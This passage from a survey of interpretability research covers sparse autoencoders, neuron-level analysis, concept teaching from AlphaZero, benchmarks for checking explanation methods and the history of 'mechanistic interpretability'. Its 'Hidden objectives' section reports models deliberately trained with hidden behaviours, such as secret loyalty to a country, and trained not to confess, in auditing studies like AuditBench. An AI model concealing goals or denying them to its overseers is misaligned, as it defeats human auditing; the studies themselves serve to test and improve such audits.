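Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. About 30% of the features matched.

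Leask and colleagues advised choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. That's sensible for someone who wants a useful tool, but it gives up the original aim of recovering the model's own concepts, since those can't change with the size of the dictionary.

The part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to rebuild also matters. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing activations with the best autoencoders' versions usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate is an extrapolation, but it corrects the common and misleading habit of reporting loss on an ordinary scale, where an increase of a few tenths looks small even when it cancels out most of the training.

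### AxBench and the DeepMind tests

The features could still be useful without being canonical. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they help people detect a concept or make a model write about it. The tests used Google's Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts taken from the published descriptions of autoencoder features, so each concept should have had a matching feature.

For detection, they reported the AUC. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

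| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Direction trained on labelled examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

The last two rows separate the effect of the features from the effect of their descriptions. Choosing the feature by its performance on labelled examples instead of its description raised detection from 0.70 to 0.92, which means bad descriptions caused many of the detection failures. Choosing features this way didn't help with steering.

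Google DeepMind's team had a similar experience in its 2025 tests on harmful prompts. The researchers suspected that their autoencoders did worse than linear probes because the training data was ordinary web text, so they trained some on conversations, which closed about half the gap.

In both tests, the researchers knew the concept in advance and had labelled examples of it, so one would expect a probe to win. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) made that argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They thought sparse autoencoders were better suited to questions where nobody has a complete list of possible answers, such as what distinguishes headlines that attract clicks. A researcher can then use the features to form hypotheses and test them on new data, and the features don't have to be canonical for that purpose.

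Reading features to find out what a model is doing also has practical problems. Anthropic reported in 2026 that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or specific word choices. Its researchers have tried averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn to get a shorter list.

### Back to neurons

By late 2026, several researchers had returned to studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. Arora and Wu had also led AxBench.

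In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition, which he had helped to find. In the original example, a circuit in Inception v1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, supposedly for later neurons to recover. Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review.

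The neurons in Inception's last layer had looked especially incoherent. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different kinds of car, but these neurons didn't mix unrelated things.

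In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures arose because a neuron began detecting more things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

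Cammarata admits in the essay that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one thing. A reader who knows the neuron's history can see how "diy" and "iy" are connected, but someone given only the final neuron might reasonably call them two concepts. Cammarata argued that the reason things share a neuron matters more than how many there are. That is fair, because the reason separates a growing concept from an arbitrary mixture, but it also makes whether a neuron has "one job" a judgement about the explanation as much as about the neuron.

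*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Leask's former co-author Curt Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, reported measurements on another Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This was an easy test, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to.

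A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could have repaired. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about the strongest activations, though they are a weaker guide to moderate ones.

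The small share of neurons is less reassuring in a large model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. No one can read 286,000 descriptions to explain one token, though explaining a particular answer might take far fewer, because most of those neurons may be irrelevant to it.

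### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) defended the use of neurons for interpretability by examining both what activates them and what they contribute to a model's output. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. A neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

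One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. So a neuron that is polysemantic in its inputs can still have a clear meaning in its output, and both sides in the dispute can be right about it.

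They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Part of the dispute about superposition is over where to look for it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where information needs to be compressed much more, but not in the neurons, where overlapping features would create too much noise. If that is right, neurons could be readable even if features overlap in the residual stream, where many researchers train their autoencoders.

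Some researchers doubted that the return to neurons changed much. *Media Monitor* relays three objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because people can know the main job of most neurons and still understand very little about how those neurons produce an answer together.

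Neurons do have a practical advantage, since nobody has to train a second network to find them. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their descriptions and used them to steer models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoders had also done worse than trained probes, so using neurons instead of autoencoder features doesn't remove the advantage of having labels.

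Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from searching for a complete set of units. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to decompose networks into interpretable components and now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

### Labels in English

Researchers usually finish by giving each neuron or autoencoder feature a short English description, which brings human concepts back in. A feature may correspond to nothing people have a word for, but the person or language model labeling it will choose the nearest familiar phrase. If no phrase fits, the feature gets a low score, as a unit outside the list of concepts did in Bau and colleagues' method. A list of a model's "most interpretable" features is therefore partly a list of the features that most resemble human concepts.

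Natural language autoencoders depend on English even more heavily. Anthropic (2026) built them from two language models. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The text takes the place of the list f, so the second model receives information about the activation only through words.

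A paragraph of English can convey an idea that has no name, but a human reader could misunderstand a description that helps the second model.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues used probes to find human concepts inside it, such as which side has more valuable pieces. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including Been Kim, looked for concepts that people lack, and avoided labels by teaching those concepts through examples. The paper first appeared in 2023, and the journal PNAS published it in 2025.

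The researchers began with positions where a strong version of AlphaZero and a somewhat weaker one chose different moves, assuming that the stronger version had learned something relevant. AlphaZero explores many continuations before moving. The researchers compared the activations along its preferred continuation with those along a worse one, and searched for a vector that scored the preferred continuation higher at every step.

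They also wanted the vector to have few nonzero entries. If the activations were (3, 5, 1) for the preferred continuation and (3, 2, 1) for the worse one, the vector (0, 1, 0) would be enough to distinguish them. This sparsity requirement resembles the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, but the vector is meant to explain a choice rather than just reconstruct the activations.

Most of the resulting vectors were useless, so the researchers filtered them in two steps:

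1. *Teachability.* They collected the positions that best illustrated each concept and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet choose the right moves in such positions. They kept the concept only if this student then did better on other positions involving the same concept. About 97.6% of the concepts failed.
2. *Novelty.* They compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on games between strong human players. They kept a concept only if its vector was easier to rebuild from patterns in AlphaZero's games. This removed another 27.1%.

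The first filter tests whether a machine can learn the concept, much as Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed, which doesn't guarantee that a person could. The second shows that the concept is unusual in human play, but grandmasters might still know it and consider it too risky to use.

In the final test, four leading grandmasters each solved a set of puzzles illustrating three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

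| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each set | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, though the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. If the puzzles were independent, luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. But there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero plays.

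The players were scored on how well they predicted AlphaZero's moves, which is a form of forward simulation. The scores therefore test whether the players learned something about the model. They probably also learned something about chess, because AlphaZero plays better than they do.

The players' success also doesn't show that they acquired the concept in AlphaZero's form. They could have found a human idea that happened to lead to the same moves. To tell which idea the players used, researchers would need positions where the two lead to different moves.

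### New words

Examples work well in chess, where a position fits on one board and a strong program can supply the best move. But they are a slow way to discuss a concept, so Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed giving machine concepts new words. They argued that a good new word needs a useful level of abstraction, general enough that people have reason to use it often and specific enough to be informative.

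In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for properties such as flattery, wrong answers and short responses, then asked the model what each word meant. They tested each definition by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether it had the same effect. This is a sensible test because a definition that merely sounded right would fail.

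Some definitions passed for reasons a person wouldn't guess. For one of the words that produced short responses, the model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking for a "lack" answer did make responses shorter. The researchers called such terms machine-only synonyms. They could use "lack" to control the model, but a person reading it in a definition would learn almost nothing about what the model would do.

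A bank that needs to know whether its model uses race should test for race directly, since it already has a word for that concept. New words for a model's concepts are more useful where the model may have learned something that people don't know, as in chess.

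## Checking methods against models whose workings are known

A bank can test its model's predictions because it knows which past borrowers repaid, but it has no similar record of how the model reached them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* that if researchers knew how much each pixel of a photograph had mattered to a network, estimating importance would be an ordinary supervised learning problem, and they could check the estimates against the right answers.

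People can't supply the correct explanation of a network's decision, because the pixels a person would use to recognise a wolf may not be the ones the network used. Two workshop papers proposed standards that didn't depend on human judges. Later researchers built models whose workings they had planned, so that they would have a correct answer to check methods against.

### Closeness to a true solution

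Neuroscientists train linear models to predict a person's mental state from recordings of brain activity. They then plot the weights as a map of the brain, hoping to learn where and when the activity happens. At the New York workshop, Kia and Passerini (2016), in *Interpretability in Linear Brain Decoding*, complained that nobody had formally defined the interpretability of such maps, and proposed a definition that assumes the true weights are known. A researcher trains the model on m resampled versions of the data and calculates

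η = (cos α₁ + cos α₂ + … + cos αₘ) ÷ m

Here αⱼ is the angle between the weights of model j and the true weights. The interpretability η is 1 if every model's weights point in the same direction as the true weights, and 0 if they are all at right angles to them.

Kia and Passerini's toy example has two measurements. The first is 1.5 in one mental state and −1.5 in the other, plus noise. The second is only noise, so the true weights are (1, 0). But the noise in the second measurement tends to go the opposite way from the noise in the first, so a model can use the second to cancel some of the noise in the first. Adding twice the second measurement to the first reduces the variance of the noise from 1.02 to 0.42. The most accurate classifier did almost exactly this, with an accuracy of 98.8% and an interpretability of 0.45. A classifier with a heavy penalty on its weights gave no weight to the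 second measurement, and had an accuracy of 92.9% and an interpretability of 1. Kia and Passerini suggested choosing models by a weighted average of accuracy and interpretability, which favours the heavily penalised classifier.

The "true solution" in this definition is a fact about the brain, not about the model. The accurate classifier relies on the second measurement, so an explanation that reported this would be faithful. It would mislead only someone who took the weights as a map of where the brain is active. This is Räz's distinction between understanding a model and using a model to understand the world. The definition therefore doesn't establish what the model did, which the weights of a linear model already show.

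Kia and Passerini admitted that the true solution isn't available for real brains. For real recordings, Kia's longer paper, *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding* (2016), uses a heuristic instead, which limits how good the score can be.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues, who included Been Kim, presented their test at the Stockholm workshop two years later. They called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It compares methods that score the importance of pixels:

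1. Train a network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 test photographs, and use the method to rank the pixels of every photograph.
2. Replace a share of the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and measure its accuracy on altered test photographs.

Hooker and colleagues blanked out the pixels that a method ranked as most important, retrained the network on the altered pictures, and measured the loss of accuracy. A larger loss indicated a better method. Retraining is necessary because a network that has never seen blanked-out pixels may fail just because the pictures look strange, while a network trained on such pictures can learn to ignore the blanks. When they skipped the retraining, accuracy fell much further.

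They also removed pixels at random, as a baseline. Without any removal, the network was 76.2% accurate. These are the results after removing 90% of the pixels:

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 67.5% |
| Gradient | 67.8% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |
| Integrated gradients, squared and averaged | 30.1% |
| Guided Backprop, squared and averaged | 17.0% |
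| Gradient, squared and averaged | 10.8% |

All three ordinary methods did worse than the random baseline. The last three rows come from running a method on several noisy copies of each photograph, squaring the scores and averaging them. Averaging alone didn't beat the baseline, and squaring alone beat it only slightly. The researchers couldn't explain why the combination worked so well.

A later version of the paper added two more collections of photographs and an edge detector, which uses no network. On all three collections, removing the 90% of pixels that the edge detector ranked highest reduced accuracy more than removing the 90% that the plain gradient ranked highest. This fits the suspicion raised by the tests with random weights that an outline can look like an explanation.

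But a map that does worse than random isn't necessarily wrong. Photographs are highly redundant, and a network could still reach 45.4% accuracy after the researchers removed 99% of the pixels at random. Suppose a bank's records list each borrower's debt in both dollars and euros, and its model uses only the dollars, so the correct explanation is "dollars". If the bank deletes that column and retrains, the new model will use the euros and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation will get the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem for simple models that ignore some of their inputs, but thought the test valid for deep networks, where every input can contribute. I doubt that deep networks are exempt, since they can also learn to give one of two redundant inputs almost no weight.

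Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the shape of the removed area also matters a great deal. They compared two ways of removing half the pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which used any information about a model. A retrained network was 71% accurate when the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate when they were removed as one random rectangle.

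Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. In a variant of the test meant to remove other biases, it helped in 78 of 81. Among unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in scores, so part of the squared and averaged maps' advantage may come from their smoothness. They advised researchers to report smoothness alongside the score and not to rank methods by the score alone.

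### Planting the answer in the data

Retraining also produces a different network from the one the map was supposed to explain. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), Yang and Kim avoided this by controlling what the original networks had to learn. They cut out objects such as dogs and backpacks and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, 100,000 in all.

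They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same pictures. To check that only the object network relied on the objects, they removed the objects from the pictures. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the same as guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The dog's pixels clearly matter more to the object network, though nobody knows exactly how important they are to either network.

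Yang and Kim used this knowledge in three tests:

- *Model contrast* is the average importance a method gives the object's pixels in the object network, minus the average it gives them in the scene network. It should be large.
- *Input dependence* is the share of pictures in which the scene network's map gives the pasted object less importance than the scenery it covers.
- *Input independence* uses a picture of a dog that the researchers adjusted until adding it hardly changed the network's output. The score is the share of pictures in which adding the dog changes the importance of that area by less than 10%.

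TCAV and GradCAM did best on model contrast. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best on input dependence, and were the only methods that didn't usually highlight the irrelevant dog in the last test. Most of the others gave the dog much more importance in over 80% of pictures. Guided Backprop's maps barely changed between networks, as in the earlier tests with random weights.

The rankings differed between tests. The gradient, for example, did well on the last two but poorly on model contrast. TCAV scores a whole class instead of a single picture, so only the first test applied to it. All three tests check only for features that a method wrongly marks as important, not for important features that it misses.

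### Compiling a program into a network

Pasting objects into pictures shows which part of a picture matters, but not how the network uses it. To check a mechanistic method, researchers need to know the steps the network follows. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training.

One of the programs calculates the share of letters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer writes a 1 for each "x" and a 0 for any other letter. An attention head then averages those numbers over the text so far. Each variable in the program has a separate place in the network's activations, so a researcher can check an explanation against the program line by line.

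Lindner and colleagues offered these networks as test cases but didn't score any interpretability methods on them. Arthur Conmy and others soon used some of them to test ACDC, a program that searches for circuits by intervening on a network's connections and discarding those that make little difference. In that test, ACDC did about as well as subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts of a network to keep.

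### Imposing a circuit during training

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) combined known programs with ordinary training to produce 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the planned circuit comes from a compiled program. The other uses a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for choosing the right name.

The researchers first assign each step of the circuit to a component of a new network, such as an attention head. Training then rewards three things:

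1. The network gives the right answers.
2. When the researchers replace a step's value with its value from another input, in both the circuit and the network, the two still give the same output.
3. When they replace the activation of a component outside the circuit, the network's output doesn't change.

An earlier training method lacked the third requirement. Networks trained that way gave the right answers and passed the swapping test, but components outside the planned circuit still affected the output, so the plan did not fully describe how the networks worked. With all three requirements, the researchers trained the main networks until they passed every swap on the validation data.

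Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks and used the AUC to measure how well each one separated the connections in the true circuit from the rest. ACDC did best and clearly beat subnetwork probing, scoring higher in about 74% of pairs of results, one from each method. That difference had been hard to see when researchers relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, which may be wrong. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection, did poorly. A version that averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

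### Scoring larger models without an answer key

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with four tasks and five models. One track tests methods for finding the circuit that performs a task, and the other tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable that the task requires.

The scores in both tracks come mainly from interventions. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition based on the benchmark, the organisers measured each circuit's faithfulness at a range of sizes and combined the results. To test where a method had located a variable, they changed the variable's value there and checked whether the model's behaviour changed as expected. In these tests, researchers know in advance how the behaviour should change, but not how the model works.

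Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods for finding circuits estimated each component's effect or learned which components to keep. The best method for locating variables was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn a linear alignment map of the kind used in causal abstraction. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons for this task.

Entrants in the competition improved results on both tracks. For circuits, combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects helped. For variables, non-linear methods brought substantial gains, but these need more caution because a flexible non-linear map can do part of the computation itself, as Sutter and colleagues had shown.

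### Hidden objectives

Researchers can also plant a behaviour and see whether an auditor finds it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a language model they trained to have a hidden objective. The Taboo game, in which activation oracles had to name a secret word, is the same kind of test.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers planted some behaviours by training on synthetic documents and others by training on demonstrations, then trained the models not to confess when asked. To compare how much each tool helped, they had an AI agent investigate each model with different sets of tools.

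The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, which an auditor can do without access to the model's activations. This result helps in choosing an auditing tool, but it doesn't rank explanations of how the models work. Sheshadri and colleagues know which behaviour they planted, but not which weights and activations produce it. An agent could correctly report that a model is secretly loyal to some country without knowing how the network represents that loyalty.

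### Do planted models resemble ordinary ones?

Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of the space available. None of their features overlap, so a method designed to untangle overlapping features would have none to untangle.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single conversion that squeezed each network's activations into fewer numbers and left the other weights unchanged. The network that calculates the share of "x"s worked as well with 6 numbers as with its original 14. But a network that sorts a list worked differently after compression. The compiled version recorded each item's new position by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed version apparently used a single number. It still sorted almost perfectly,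 but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's stayed at around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers could no longer be sure that the program described the network, and they had compiled the network to have that certainty.

InterpBench's networks are a compromise between compiled and ordinary networks. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary networks trained on the same tasks. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network, removed the components it excluded and measured the remaining accuracy. The results for InterpBench's networks tracked those for ordinary networks more closely than the results for compiled networks did.

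They also reported some evidence against their own networks. The output changed when they replaced activations outside the circuit with zeros, rather than with averages or values from other inputs. They thought this might mean the circuits aren't entirely accurate, although many researchers consider zeros an unreliable test. Each network also performs only one small task, so it has too few features for a fair test of sparse autoencoders.

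In AuditBench, the difficulty of auditing a model depended heavily on how researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder still. A success rate on such models therefore doesn't show how likely a company's auditors are to find a behaviour that arose by accident.

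The usual reply is that passing tests on planted models is a minimum requirement for a method. Lindner and colleagues described tests on compiled networks this way. Yang and Kim argued that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, and Gupta and colleagues made a similar argument for InterpBench.

The reply is reasonable when planted models differ from ordinary ones only by being simpler, but they can also be unusual in ways that make a particular method do worse. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because the networks had been trained to pass every swap. They suggested this as a reason why subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching did badly. If so, those methods might do better on an ordinary network. A failure on a planted model is good evidence against a method only once researchers have ruled out such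 side effects.

### More than one right answer

All these benchmarks would be easier to interpret if each behaviour had one correct explanation. A simple function shows why it may not. Exclusive or, or XOR, is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are two circuits that compute it, each with two units:

- *Circuit 1* adds the inputs and subtracts 2 if both are present: max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1).
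- *Circuit 2* looks for either input without the other: max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a).

| a | b | Units in circuit 1 | Output | Units in circuit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

If a network contained only one of these circuits, its weights would show which one. But suppose a network contains both, adds their outputs and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5. Switching off either circuit reduces a total of 2 to 1, which is still above 0.5, so every answer stays the same and each circuit alone gets a perfect faithfulness score.

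The choice between the two circuits matters when the inputs change. If both inputs are 0.5, circuit 1 gives 1 and circuit 2 gives 0, so the network's total is 1 and it outputs "yes". Someone who accepted circuit 2 as the explanation would have predicted "no".

A single circuit can also have more than one interpretation. The second unit in circuit 1 is 1 when both inputs are 1. A researcher who reads 1 as "true" will say the unit detects "both", and one who reads 0 as "true" will say it detects "not both". The difference hardly matters for one unit, but in a larger circuit many such choices can produce descriptions that look like different algorithms.

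In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues tested how often a network has more than one valid explanation. They trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation and check each one against the standards that mechanistic researchers use. Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and more than one algorithm matched the network's internal steps.

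Tiny networks on toy tasks might be a special case, so *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined language models from three families as they answered ordinary questions. It took groups of neurons that were enough to produce an answer and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The problem therefore occurs in real language models too, but its severity varies by answer, and researchers can measure it.

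One response, discussed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, is to require an explanation to pass several different tests. In the XOR network, each circuit on its own would fail a completeness test, leaving the explanation that the network runs both.

Non-uniqueness also limits what a benchmark with a single planted circuit can measure. InterpBench's training penalises components outside the planned circuit for affecting the output, which discourages the network from developing a second circuit for the same task. GPT-2 small has that kind of redundancy in its backup heads. A method could therefore score perfectly on InterpBench but find only one of several sufficient circuits in GPT-2 small.

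## What "mechanistic interpretability" has been taken to mean

Researchers can't check an explanation against a known correct one, except in models built with a known mechanism, such as InterpBench's. They also disagree about what makes an explanation mechanistic. Chris Olah introduced the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for a fairly specific kind of research, and within four years people were using it in at least four senses.

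### Why Olah wanted a new word

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the phrase to a series of articles that Olah and other OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. At the time, most interpretability research on images produced saliency maps, and tests like Adebayo and colleagues' had made people increasingly sceptical of them. Olah has since confirmed that he chose the phrase to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. Saliency maps mark pixels, whereas Olah and his co-authors aimed in the first article to explain neurons "in terms of their weights".

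In 2021, after several of the researchers had moved to Anthropic, Nelson Elhage and colleagues explicitly defined mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse-engineer the detailed computations of transformers. They compared it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which has usually lost the names and comments that explain what each step is for.

Elhage and colleagues also wrote that large language models kept surprising their developers, sometimes harmfully. They argued that reading the models' computations might explain known safety problems and even help people anticipate problems in models not yet built. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes their reasoning at length.

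### Four senses

Saphra and Wiegreffe found people using "mechanistic interpretability" for:

- research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network (the *narrow technical* sense);
- any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or activations (the *broad technical* sense);
- any research by members of the community that grew up around Olah's work (the *narrow cultural* sense);
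- all interpretability research, especially on language models (the *broad cultural* sense).

In the narrow cultural sense, the label depends on who wrote a paper, whatever method they used. The researcher Jacob Andreas wrote that the main difference seemed to be "the authors' social network".

The cultural senses arose when Olah's colleagues turned from images to language in 2021. Studying circuits had been new in computer vision, but researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of language networks since at least 2016. They had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018 and had already argued about attention weights and probes.

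Many of the newcomers had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. They often entered the field because they believed advanced AI could threaten human existence and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

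Many NLP researchers didn't know this work existed. When it began to appear at conferences, they recognised their own methods in it. Yonatan Belinkov complained that one paper had ignored about five years of research on its subject, and Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

Attempts to draw a technical line between the two communities failed. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. The guide counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique, which used patching to edit a language model. Mechanistic researchers also adopted gradient-based attribution, which is closely related to the saliency methods that Olah had wanted to leave behind. NLP researchers, in turn, began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe offer some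 practical reasons for this, including students, grants and free pizza.

Saphra and Wiegreffe had both worked in the older community, and Wiegreffe had co-written "Attention is not not Explanation", so the newcomers might tell parts of this history differently. But patching shows that readers could infer little about a paper's methods from the label "mechanistic".

### One circuit under several definitions

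A circuit for a simple behaviour shows how far the definitions differ. Suppose a text mentions "Mira Tolvan" and later "Mira" again. A language model will often predict "Tolvan" next, even if the name never appeared in its training data. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues attributed this ability to *induction heads*. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous word to each word's activations, so the activations for "Tolvan" record that it follows "Mira". At the second "Mira", an induction head in a later layer uses this record to attend to "Tolvan" and raise its score as the next word.

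Saphra and Wiegreffe use induction heads as their example of a mechanistic explanation in the narrow technical sense. The explanation covers only part of the route from input to output, which the narrow sense allows. Some researchers want a complete causal pathway, which would also include how the model recognises that the text is repeating itself and how it gets from attending to the earlier word to predicting it. Few people have adopted this stricter requirement, which would exclude most early mechanistic work.

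Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a definition with four conditions. An explanation has to be:

- *Model-level*. It explains the network itself, and not the software around it that chooses words from the network's probabilities, calls tools or combines several models.
- *Ontic*. It refers to things that really exist in the network. A LIME surrogate fails this condition, because its weights are nowhere in the model it imitates.
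- *Causal-mechanistic*. It traces, step by step, how the cause produces the effect. A correlation isn't enough, and neither is a general law or a purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood".
- *Falsifiable*. It makes predictions that a test could contradict, as their companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) puts it. For example, switching off the induction heads should make the model worse at completing "Mira".

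They also want explanations to be *explanatorily faithful*, meaning that the intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. This is stricter than the faithfulness score for circuits. An explanation of the XOR network could pass on that score while mentioning only one of the network's two circuits.

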